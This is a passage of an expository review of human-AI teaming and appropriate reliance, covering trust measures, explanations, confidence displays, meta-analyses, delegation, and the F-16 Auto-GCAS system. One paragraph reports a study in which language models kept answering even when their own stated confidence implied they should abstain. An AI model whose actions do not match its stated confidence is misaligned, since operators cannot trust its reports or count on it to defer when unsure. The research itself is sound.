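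Conversational agents have made real progress on several of these, including negotiating goals and accepting direction, but predictability is harder. Klein and his co-authors noticed that making an agent more adaptable may also make it less predictable, and systems that learn and receive updates have this problem. The paper is best read as a demanding specification, and Klein and Woods were among those who later expressed doubts about the word "team".

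The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would stop calling machines teammates. In a passage that the National Academies quote, he asks whether designers can live up to the image of a perfect teammate or whether users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves a person's goals and the person stays in control. He has also argued that more automation need not mean less human control, although Sheridan's ten levels might suggest that it does. A digital camera, for example, sets focus and exposure by itself, but the photographer sees a preview, can override the settings and decides when to take the picture.

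The committee defends the word "team" by defining it as a group of members with different roles who rely on one another to reach a common goal. An AI member must also have some autonomy. Members need not be human or have equal authority or responsibility, so a search dog qualifies, but a useful tool such as a soldier's helmet or map does not. The committee wants people to remain in charge and advises against giving AI systems human-like features. It thinks the word is useful because it leads designers to focus on coordination and mutual support, which matter more as machines become more capable.

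Both sides could be right, because they have different audiences in mind. The committee is addressing researchers and designers, for whom "teammate" is a list of capabilities to build. Shneiderman is thinking of users, who take the word as a promise about what the system can do. The committee conceded in 2022 that AI systems fell "substantially short" of being effective teammates, so the word describes what designers hope to achieve and is a poor guide to what an operator should expect today. Using it is hard to reconcile with the training chapter's criticism that people expect too much of AI.

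Usage since then supports Shneiderman's worry. Holland and colleagues describe human-AI teams as near-peers that often share the authority to decide, although the committee had insisted that human authority was compatible with teaming. In *TG of the Month*, a newsletter article for human factors specialists, Asiala and McCarthy write that people already team with AI when they use satellite navigation or search the web, which hardly meets the committee's test of mutual dependence. If one word covers both a route planner and a near-peer that shares in the decision, an operator learns very little from it. Some of the European designers asked whether they wanted teaming at all or "just a tool" that is helpful. For most purposes it is safer to state who may act, who can stop the action and what each side needs to know, because these can go into a requirement whatever anyone calls the machine.

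### Operators as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, develops the comparison with animals that the committee only sketched. He writes mainly about opaque and sometimes unpredictable military systems, and he uses the handlers of combat dogs as a model for their operators. A handler can't inspect a dog's reasoning, but she trusts the dog because she has worked with it long enough to sense when it is likely to misbehave, and she decides when to let it off the leash. Wood concludes that familiarity matters more than transparency, though he allows that good explanations can help someone already familiar with the system.

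Future handlers would be present while engineers train the AI. They would learn what data it was trained on, watch it make mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, a handler could refuse to use the system if the risk to civilians seemed too high, and would be accountable for what it did. Afterwards, the handler would help find faults and have a say in retraining.

Wood acknowledges that the comparison between dogs and AI systems has limits. Copies of the same software can make the same mistake on many platforms at once, whereas one dog's mistake does not spread to other dogs. Dogs err out of fear or excitement, and AI systems err because of bad data, programming faults or enemy interference, so a handler has to look for different signs. Attachment is another risk. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.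 He suggests keeping the software separate from the vehicle that carries it, so that a unit that loses the vehicle can keep the familiar system.

Handlers could attend the training of a small, specialised system, but a company that trains a general-purpose model on vast amounts of data can't invite every future operator, and they would have little to watch. Sarter and Woods's study of 737 pilots also showed that long experience gives less warning of rare failures than Wood hopes. Deliberately trying to break the system addresses this problem better than familiarity alone, and is probably the most useful part of the proposal.

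Clear responsibility may make a handler more careful, but it does not give her the time or information to prevent an error, as the case of Patriot's tactical director showed. A handler should answer for a decision only if she had a realistic chance to make it well, and that chance depends on design, staffing and training.

Updates may be the greatest difficulty. When a supplier replaces a model, the system's behaviour can change overnight, which a dog's temperament does not, and the handler's feel for it is still based on the old version. The proposal would therefore need something like a pilot's type rating for each substantial update. Before their unit relies on the updated system, handlers would have to show that they can still predict where it will fail.

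## Experiments on when people rely on AI advice

Testing whether operators can predict a system's failures requires a measure of how well they rely on it. Researchers have developed several such measures in experiments where people answer questions and can accept or reject an AI system's advice. The participants are rarely trained operators. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 of these studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Twenty used lay people or online workers, and seven used a simulated AI system instead of a real one.

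### Uptake and resistance

The simplest measures of reliance count how often people follow the AI's advice, whether or not it is right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Someone who accepts every recommendation, right or wrong, gets the maximum on both.

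In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed a better pair of measures for experiments in which participants answer, see the AI's advice and answer again. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas. Each measure is a fraction between 0 and 1, the share of the relevant cases in which the person's final answer was right. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the AI gave the same answer, because a person who would have reached that answer anyway may not have relied on the AI.

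To see how the rates affect results, suppose the operator at the coastal radar post labels 1,000 ships as suspicious or harmless. On her own she is right 70 per cent of the time, and the software is right 80 per cent of the time. Their errors are independent, so she is still right 70 per cent of the time on the ships that the software gets wrong.

| Who is right at first | Ships | Right in the end: uptake 0.7, resistance 0.5 | Right in the end: uptake 0.7, resistance 0.8 |
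|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Only the software | 240 | 168 | 168 |
| Only the operator | 140 | 70 | 112 |
| Neither | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **798** | **840** |

The calculation assumes that the operator keeps her label whenever the software gives the same one, even when both are wrong. With a resistance of 0.5, the pair labels 798 ships correctly, two fewer than the software alone. With a resistance of 0.8, it labels 840 correctly. The pair does as well as the software alone at a resistance of about 0.51.

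Cruder measures, such as how often the operator switches or how often her final answers match the software's, would not show this. When she gets 798 ships right, she switches in 238 of the 380 disagreements, or 63 per cent. Another operator could switch just as often and get anywhere from 658 to 938 ships right, depending on which answers she changed. When the first operator's resistance rises to 0.8, her final answers match the software's less often (816 times instead of 858), but more of them are right.

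It is generous to assume that the operator and the software make independent errors, because a ship that is hard for one to identify is often hard for the other. If the operator was wrong about every ship that the software got wrong, the pair could never get more than 800 right. The software also becomes harder for the operator to beat as it improves. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, there are 285 ships that only the software gets right and 35 that only the operator does. To beat the software, she would have to accept about 88 per cent of the correct advice that contradicts her, even if she never gave up a right answer of her own.

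### Learning where an AI system errs

To accept an AI's good advice and reject its bad advice, people need a mental model of where the AI fails. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used an online game to study how people form such a model. Paid players worked with an AI called Marvin to decide whether objects of various shapes, colours and sizes were defective. The researchers assigned the correct labels at random, so players could not get better at the task itself and could only learn when to trust Marvin.

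The AI adviser, Marvin, was right 80 per cent of the time. Accepting its answer earned four cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could also press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. A player who always accepted would earn nothing on average (80 times four cents minus 20 times 16), the same as a player who always computed. But Marvin's errors followed a rule, such as failing on every blue square. A player who worked out that rule could compute the blue squares, accept everything else and earn $3.20 per hundred objects.

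Players found this easier when the rule involved few features and Marvin always failed where it applied. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Beyond Accuracy* that developers consider these properties as well as accuracy when they choose a model. By that standard, most learned systems are hard to work with, because nobody can describe their failures as simply as "blue squares". Developers can help by testing the system and telling users how it performs on particular groups of cases, as in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023).

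The researchers then changed Marvin halfway through a game of 150 objects, raising its accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. For some players, the update was compatible with what they had learned. For example, Marvin now failed only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For others, the update introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right. Compatible updates raised the players' earnings. Players who got incompatible updates earned less than a group whose Marvin had never improved, because they had to learn the new rule from their losses.

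An update that makes Marvin more accurate can still sharply reduce a player's earnings if she keeps following a rule that used to be perfect. If she still computes the blue squares after the update has moved all of Marvin's errors elsewhere, she accepts 80 answers in every hundred objects, of which 65 are right and 15 wrong. She then earns 20 cents, down from $3.20 before the update.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether ordinary retraining causes such breaks. They trained classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000 to predict whether convicts would reoffend, borrowers would default or hospital patients would die. The compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, although every retrained classifier was better overall. In the worst case, the new version was wrong in 60 per cent of the cases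 the old version had got right, and a user who had correctly learned to trust the old version in those cases would have been misled.

As a remedy, they penalised the new version during training for errors that the old version did not make. A heavy penalty reduced accuracy, but developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, adjusted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20 per cent on average and by much more for a few people.

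Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a bigger change than most updates, and players in the game found out immediately whether Marvin had been right. Operators often wait much longer to find out, so they might take longer to notice that an update has changed which errors the system makes. The compatibility score is still useful, because a navy that keeps a set of old cases with known answers could calculate it for any new version of its software and use it to decide which updates call for retraining the crew.

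### Explanations

Researchers long hoped that explanations would let people spot an AI's errors without months of experience. With the classifiers of the time, explanations mostly failed to do this. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) cites many experiments in which explanations did not produce appropriate reliance, and several in which they made reliance less appropriate. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that in the study by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations affected uptake but had no significant effect on resistance.

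Higher accuracy does not prove that an explanation has improved anyone's judgement. Suppose an explanation only made the radar operator more willing to follow the software, raising her uptake by 0.1 and lowering her resistance by 0.1. She would gain 24 right answers and lose 14, a net gain of 10. An experimenter who looked only at the total would conclude that the explanation had helped her judge the software, when it had only made her more likely to follow software that is more accurate than she is.

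*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separated the two effects in an experiment where people received advice from a system that drew on several kinds of data. The advice came either as one combined recommendation or broken down by type of data. Adding plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the combined advice and by 3.8 points with the broken-down advice. But participants corrected wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the improvement in reliance as evidence that people were better at telling right advice from wrong. So far, plain-language explanations have had much the same limits as older kinds of explanation.

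Explanations are more promising when the reader can use them to check the answer, which is what "verifiability" means in the 2023 paper's title. For example, if the radar post's software points to a registration number on the hull, the operator can look the number up to check the software's label. She learns little about whether the label is right if the software only highlights the parts of the image that influenced it.

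### Displays of confidence

An AI system can also report its confidence. Before language models, this was usually a percentage shown next to a classifier's answer. More accurate percentages did not reliably lead to better decisions. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, review one study in which people did better when the percentages were deliberately skewed, and another in which people benefited from confidence scores whether or not the scores were accurate.

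Language models usually answer in prose, without giving a percentage for how likely they are to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how much of a model's uncertainty readers pick up from its answers. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now obsolete. They recorded the probability each model assigned internally to its chosen answer, then showed 301 people the answers, most with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

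Given one right answer and one wrong answer, the models' internal probability was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. For people reading the models' normal explanations, the figure was only 59 or 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had chosen questions to cover the whole range of confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right, and some participants may have expected the models' usual performance. That would explain part of the overconfidence, but not why people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

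People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They thought an answer less likely to be correct when it began with "I am not sure" and more likely when it began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues calculated that both gaps between people and models would narrow if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence. They did this by selecting the responses in which the wording happened to match, so nobody had yet used a model that consistently worded its answers this way.

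More detail about uncertainty does not necessarily help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw one of three displays:

- **A single score** for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.
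- **A diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning** lowered that confidence further. It also reduced checking. People clicked on the sources for about 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent in the group without a display, and searched the web less.
- **Red shading on the words the model was less sure of** raised agreement with the model from 67 to 73 per cent. Agreement rose by about six points when the model was right, and by about six points when it was wrong.

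None of the displays improved accuracy, which stayed between 62 and 66 per cent in all four groups. The model's uncertainty estimates were often overconfident, so a better model might make the displays more useful. But the diagram's effect on checking should concern designers, because people may skip their own investigation when a detailed display looks like the result of one. Participants did not answer before they saw the advice, so uptake and resistance cannot be calculated from this experiment.

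AI agents may also fail to act on the confidence they state. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) asked language models to state their confidence and let them decline to answer. When the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer, the models hardly changed their behaviour and kept answering even when their stated confidence implied that they should abstain. An operator may therefore learn something from an agent's "I am not sure", but cannot count on the agent to stop and ask for help when it is unsure.

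### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach changes what people do before they see the advice. "Cognitive forcing" designs make quick acceptance harder, for instance by requiring people to answer first, wait, or ask for the advice. People who see the AI's answer of "suspicious" before making their own judgment may look only for signs that confirm it. If they have already answered "harmless", they have a disagreement to explain.

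In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, cognitive forcing and getting a second opinion were among the few interventions that improved appropriate reliance. Explanations based on examples or features had no clear effect, nor did displays of uncertainty. The review does not separate the effect of answering before seeing the AI's advice from the effects of other cognitive forcing designs, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

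Researchers can measure uptake and resistance only if people answer before seeing the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies had at least one experiment that worked this way. But answering first is itself a mild form of cognitive forcing, so people who see the AI's answer straight away, as most users do, may resist wrong advice less often than the published rates suggest.

Answering first also takes time and effort. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people over-relied less when a mistake would matter more, such as sending an unprofessional e-mail to the boss, than when they were judging the mood of a tweet. An operator who handles hundreds of routine cases a shift has little reason to answer first on every one. She could instead do so on a random sample, which would keep her in practice and give her employer a running estimate of both rates. A crew with ten seconds to decide could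 do this only in training, not during an engagement.

### When pairs beat the better partner

In the radar example, the operator improved on the software's results only at particular values of uptake and resistance. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined how often such conditions hold by combining 370 results from 106 experiments. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, nearly all before people had used conversational AI at work. Each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

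Pairs of a person and an AI system did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Results varied greatly between experiments, depending mostly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Pairs outperformed the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

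Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The figures support this if we assume that the person's and the AI's errors were independent and that people kept the answers on which they and the AI agreed. When exactly one partner was right, the pair would then have chosen the right answer about 86 per cent of the time for birds but only about 60 per cent for hotel reviews. But the pair could beat both partners on birds and fall short of the AI on hotel reviews even if people judged advice equally well in both tasks. Suppose that in each task people accepted 60 per cent of right advice when they were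 wrong and rejected 70 per cent of wrong advice when they were right. The pair would reach 83 per cent on birds, more than either partner alone, and 70 per cent on hotel reviews, less than the AI alone. This is because a person who is weaker than the AI has fewer right answers to contribute and more right advice to reject.

The type of task also mattered. Pairs showed performance losses when they chose between fixed options, and seemed to show gains when they created something, such as a text or an image. Few experiments had tested creation tasks, so the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In more than 95 per cent of the results, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments had divided the work in advance, so the analysis provides little evidence about function allocation, the decision Fitts started with.

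Generative AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis with 420 newer papers, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. As of late October 2026, human-AI pairs performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better of the two working alone. The second comparison uses only 54 experiments, and the deficit shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models tested were probably already out of date. Since newer models are more often better than the people they advise, newer experiments could well show a larger deficit.

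Human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which supports dividing the work instead of having a person review everything. Explanations were now associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. This fits the earlier finding about uptake, because people who follow a better adviser more often will score higher even if they can't tell when it is wrong. The paper calls both results exploratory, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

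An employer who may choose freely should read these averages as a reason to consider letting the better partner work alone. Many cannot choose freely, because law, ethics or safety requires a person to decide. For them the comparison with the person alone is the relevant one, and it is favourable. The averages do not cover tasks that neither partner can do alone, and they leave out what happens to people's skills over time. (The later section on medicine takes up AI systems and radiologists' errors.)

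### Documents or practice

These experiments mostly studied people with little preparation. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of introducing an operator to a machine partner. Each of the 60 participants, university students and staff who played video games, flew a simulated surveillance aircraft alongside a computer-controlled one. The pair had to identify targets and fly closer to find the range of any weapons. Flying within a weapon's range damaged the aircraft, but the computer-controlled one could withstand more damage.

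Twenty participants read a six-page document modelled on the "model cards" that developers publish with machine-learning models. It described how the computer partner planned its path and chose targets, and what its strengths and weaknesses were. Another twenty flew a practice round with the partner. The remaining twenty learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes.

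The average scores were almost the same, at 1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the control group. The groups played differently, though, especially in the first two rounds. Both prepared groups were quicker to send the sturdier aircraft after the weapons. Many of the readers gave it all the dangerous work, which reliably earned about 1,300 points but ruled out the bonus for finishing early. They also steered it by hand more often and used its automatic mode less. Those who had practised were more willing to try the automatic mode, because they had already seen what it did during practice, when nothing was at stake. But they understood less about how the partner chose its targets, and reported more effort and frustration.

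Neither method clearly improved understanding. On three questions about what the partner would do next, both prepared groups averaged about 1.85 correct answers and the control group 1.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Eight of the participants who prepared by reading said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read, and most participants found the partner's exact formulas too complicated to help during play. Within the prepared groups, people who already knew about AI did somewhat worse on the questions than the others, apparently because they expected the partner to behave like systems they knew. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)* reached a compatible conclusion from another game, that people need to analyse an AI agent's behaviour as well as understand its technology.

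Bowers and colleagues sensibly recommend combining a document, structured practice and free experimentation, but they did not test the combination. Their results also apply only partly to learned systems, because their "AI teammate" followed fixed rules. Its designers needed only six pages to describe exactly how it chose a target. A document for a learned system would have to report how often the system succeeds in different conditions, and would need revising with each update. One round of practice also shows an operator only a few of the cases that matter, so instructors would have to choose those cases deliberately, as Sarter and Woods did for airline pilots.

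### What calibration demands of delegation

If people are poor at deciding when to rely on the AI, software could decide for them. In delegation, a rule sends each case either to the AI or to a person. Online platforms moderate content this way, with a model removing obviously prohibited material and people judging the doubtful cases. Nalisnick and colleagues worked out mathematically what information such a rule needs.

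Their analysis concerns the calibration of predictions, a statistical concept related to calibrated trust. Software is calibrated if, for example, 75 per cent of the ship labels it gives with 75 per cent confidence are right. Software that reports 75 per cent for every ship may be calibrated overall even though its confidence is too low in clear weather and too high in fog, much like the operator described earlier who trusted a camera system moderately in all weathers. Finer calibration means that the percentages also hold within smaller groups, such as ships in fog or small ships in fog.

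The best delegation rule sends a case to the person whenever she is more likely than the AI to be right. Delegation doesn't change the quality of either partner's own predictions, but it requires calibrated estimates of how likely each is to be right. These estimates must be made for groups of cases small enough to separate out those where the person is better. The more varied and specialised her expertise, the smaller the groups must be.

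The demand cannot be met when the person knows something the system cannot observe. Suppose the software is right for 75 per cent of ships in fog. For 40 per cent of these ships, a radio message has told the operator which ship to expect, and she is right 95 per cent of the time. For the rest she is right 60 per cent of the time, so her average is 74 per cent. A rule that uses only the radar and camera data will send every ship in fog to the software and get 75 per cent right. A rule that also used the messages would send the ships with messages to the operator and get 83 per cent right. More radar and camera data would not close the gap, because it would not show whether the operator had received a message.

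Designers could feed the radio messages into the system, and for a radar post they probably should. But a doctor who has treated a patient for years, or an officer who has just spoken to a pilot, knows things that nobody has recorded. In those cases, someone has to let the person take over the decision. She then has to judge whether she knows better than the system, which is the skill that uptake and resistance measure.

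Merging the person's answer with the AI's also has a flaw. The methods that Nalisnick and colleagues studied preserved the AI's calibration but not the person's, because the AI gives a probability for every option and the person usually gives only a single answer. An operator might enter "harmless" whether almost certain or guessing. The proofs also assume idealised partners, each calibrated at some level of detail. Real people often aren't, which would add to the difficulties found in the theory.

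### Agreement as a measure of trust

Many researchers and developers still treat agreement with an AI as a sign of trust in it. For example, *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that estimates the user's trust during a conversation and reacts when it looks too high or too low. Whether the user accepts the chatbot's outputs counts for about 85 per cent of the estimate, and the user's own ratings for about 15 per cent. By this measure, a lawyer who accepts an answer only after checking every citation and finding them all correct would appear to trust the chatbot a great deal.

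The evidence suggests that people's acceptance of AI advice often doesn't match their trust in it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) thought poorly of AI's abilities, especially in mathematics, but relied on it heavily because it was available at two in the morning, when no teacher was. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI system explained about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reviews earlier work on personal and moral advice and notes that people may follow an AI's advice despite reservations about it, and that they scrutinise its reasoning less when they like its conclusion.

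Confusing trust with reliance is an old mistake, since Lee and See had separated the two in 2004. The distinction affects which remedies work. For example, if students rely on a system they already distrust, lowering their trust further will not make them safer, but giving them a teacher who answers questions in the evening might. Some experimenters now measure trust and reliance separately. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people respond to a language model's written reasoning, recorded separately whether participants noticed errors, whether they agreed with the verdict and whether they said they would trust the system again.

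Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, take the objection further. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a storm coming, who asks an AI system for the way. It correctly recommends the shorter path. The hiker follows it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and is hurt. By the usual measures, the hiker's reliance was appropriate because the advice was right. But the shortest path was the wrong thing to ask for, and waiting or turning back might have been better than taking either path.

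They argue that calibrating trust makes sense only for well-defined problems, where the options are known and somebody can say which answer was correct. They acknowledge two objections. The first is that people naturally judge decisions by their results, and would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success, however sound the reasoning. The second is that better mathematics could make appropriate reliance a workable idea. They answer that the mathematics also assumes known options and agreed goals.

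The objection limits the experiments but does not make them useless. Uptake and resistance work as measures for tasks such as identifying a ship, where a boarding party can later check the answer. They do not work for decisions such as whether to board the ship, which depends on the risk to the crew, the other ships waiting and what the navy is trying to achieve. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced both kinds of problem at once. An experimenter could have scored their judgement of the track as right or wrong, but whether to wait for more information depended on how much danger they were willing to accept.

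## Fighter pilots with programmed and learned flight control

Unlike the people in those experiments, a fighter pilot who has fainted in a dive cannot weigh advice, so since 2014 US Air Force F-16s have carried software that takes the controls. This programmed system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), flies the aircraft for a few seconds and then returns control to the pilot. In a separate research programme, a learned system has flown an F-16 through entire mock dogfights. Researchers tracked pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS for years, but there is much less public evidence about trust in the learned system.

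### How Auto-GCAS decides to act

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, fixated on a target, or unconscious after a hard turn has drained blood from the brain. According to Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilots' deaths.

A Pentagon safety council found in 2005-06 that the rate of these crashes had not changed, although the services had added numerous ground warning systems (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2011, *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*). Pilots switched off systems that warned too often. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly.

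Auto-GCAS works in five steps:

1. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It draws a profile of the nearby ground, based on where the aircraft is and how it is manoeuvring.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard, and returns control once the danger has passed.

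The software models this recovery, so it can estimate the last moment when the aircraft could pull up and still clear the ground. It has to act slightly earlier because the map, the measured position and the model all contain errors. But if it acts much earlier, it will interrupt pilots who were about to pull up anyway.

To find out how early a recovery could begin before pilots found it a nuisance, test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The results suggested that pilots would accept a recovery that began up to about 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The designers called this interval the nuisance budget, and all the system's errors had to fit within it.

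Earlier designers had used height above the ground instead of time. Suppose an F-16 dives towards flat land at 250 metres per second and recovers with a 5 g pull, in which the wings produce lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight. If we ignore the time it takes to roll upright and build up the pull, the aircraft loses about 210 metres recovering from a 30-degree dive and about 750 metres from a 60-degree dive. Adding 1.5 seconds of descent gives earliest acceptable heights of about 400 and 1,075 metres. A system that always acted at 400 metres would be too late for the steep dive, while one that always acted at 1,075 metres would interrupt the pilot in the shallow dive almost seven seconds before the last possible moment.

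### Why preventing collisions came third

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. One reason to put avoiding collision last is that pilots can turn Auto-GCAS off, and it protects nobody when it is off. A system that could prevent 98 per cent of these crashes would prevent about 49 per cent if half the pilots disabled it. A system that could prevent only 80 per cent, but that everyone left on, would save more people. An unwanted pull-up could also ruin an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire.

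Unwanted activations are hard to avoid because real danger is rare. Suppose software checks a million moments of flight, of which 1,000 are dangerous. If it detects 99.9 per cent of the dangers and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the safe moments, it will catch 999 dangers but also raise 9,990 false alarms. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms will be real, so a pilot who assumes that the next one is false will usually be right.

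| False alarms, as a share of safe moments | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 999 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 999 | about 100 | 91% |

Perfect detection would add only one real alarm to each row. Reducing false alarms does far more to raise the chance that an alarm is real, and the false-alarm rate must be even lower when danger is rarer than one moment in 1,000.

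Waiting until the last moment gives pilots who are diving on purpose time to pull up themselves, and it means that a larger proportion of those still diving are in real trouble. But it also leaves less margin for errors in the map or the aircraft's position data.

The manoeuvre also had to suit pilots. A gentle climb would have had to start earlier, and pilots would have found that a nuisance. The designers chose the wings-level, 5 g pull after test flights and comments from pilots, who already learn to recover this way. Test pilots told Lyons and colleagues that they liked the manoeuvre, and the researchers think its familiarity increased trust. Boeing's MCAS also moved an aircraft's controls without a command, but airline pilots had not heard of it and could not easily recognise what it was doing.

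### Test pilots' trust before the system entered service

The developers of Auto-GCAS had to overcome what ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) describes as "fierce resistance" from pilots, despite the system's potential to save lives. Some decision-makers held that good pilots don't crash. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, records a saying that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak". Supporters therefore promoted Auto-GCAS as an improvement in combat ability as well as safety.

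Koltai's group studied 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto-GCAS and seen it work. When asked for the highest level of automation they would accept in the system, 65 per cent chose level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer acts and then notifies the person. Most of the pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers behind the system. Some said the developers' good reputation had raised their trust before they flew with it.

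Eleven of the pilots marked on a graph how capable they had thought the system was and how much they had trusted it, at first and later. Most at first trusted it less than they thought its capability deserved. With experience they moved close to the line where trust matched perceived capability, but stayed slightly below it. Koltai and colleagues describe this as calibration, but both ratings were the pilot's own judgement, so a pilot who overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly would also have been on the line. These pilots had also helped to develop or test Auto-GCAS, so they may have judged it more favourably than other pilots would.

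The pilots disagreed about a display intended to help them anticipate the system. When Auto-GCAS detects a possible collision, two arrowheads, called chevrons, appear at the sides of the head-up display and move towards each other, meeting when the pull-up begins. Pilots can use them to recover before the system does, but also to see how much closer to the ground they can fly. Pilots who tested the system during development mostly wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use mostly wanted them on.

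The worry had some basis. Three of the 15 pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one said he was already flying lower more comfortably. Changing how they fly in this way would be misuse, since the designers assumed that pilots would fly as they always had. A pilot who uses up the safety margin to fly lower loses some of the benefit and depends more on the accuracy of the map.

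Other pilots were at risk of using Auto-GCAS too little. Several thought it would be good for their colleagues but that they were too competent to need it themselves. Rumours also lowered trust. One was that Auto-GCAS had failed in a crash, but the aircraft did not have the system. Some pilots who believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS had used another system with a similar name. Having other pilots explain the system may be a simple remedy, because the test pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology when another pilot presented it than when a manager or an engineer did.

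### What operational pilots thought, and the saves

The Air Force put Auto-GCAS into service in September 2014. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes a subsequent field study of operational pilots, planned to last four years. Researchers visited air bases to interview pilots and sent out a large survey in April 2015.

Among the 142 F-16 pilots who answered the survey, trust in Auto-GCAS was related to the pilots' own characteristics, what they had learned about the system, and the situation. Only about 12 per cent (roughly 17 pilots) reported that it had ever activated while they were flying. The rest had to judge it from sources such as briefings, the display and colleagues' accounts.

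Richardson (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, used the 142 answers to test a standard theory of technology adoption, which predicts that people use a system more when they consider it useful and easy to use. The results supported applying the theory to Auto-GCAS, but a one-time survey cannot show whether changing pilots' opinions would change what they do. The theory also fits a word processor better than a safety system that works in the background, which pilots "use" mostly by leaving it on.

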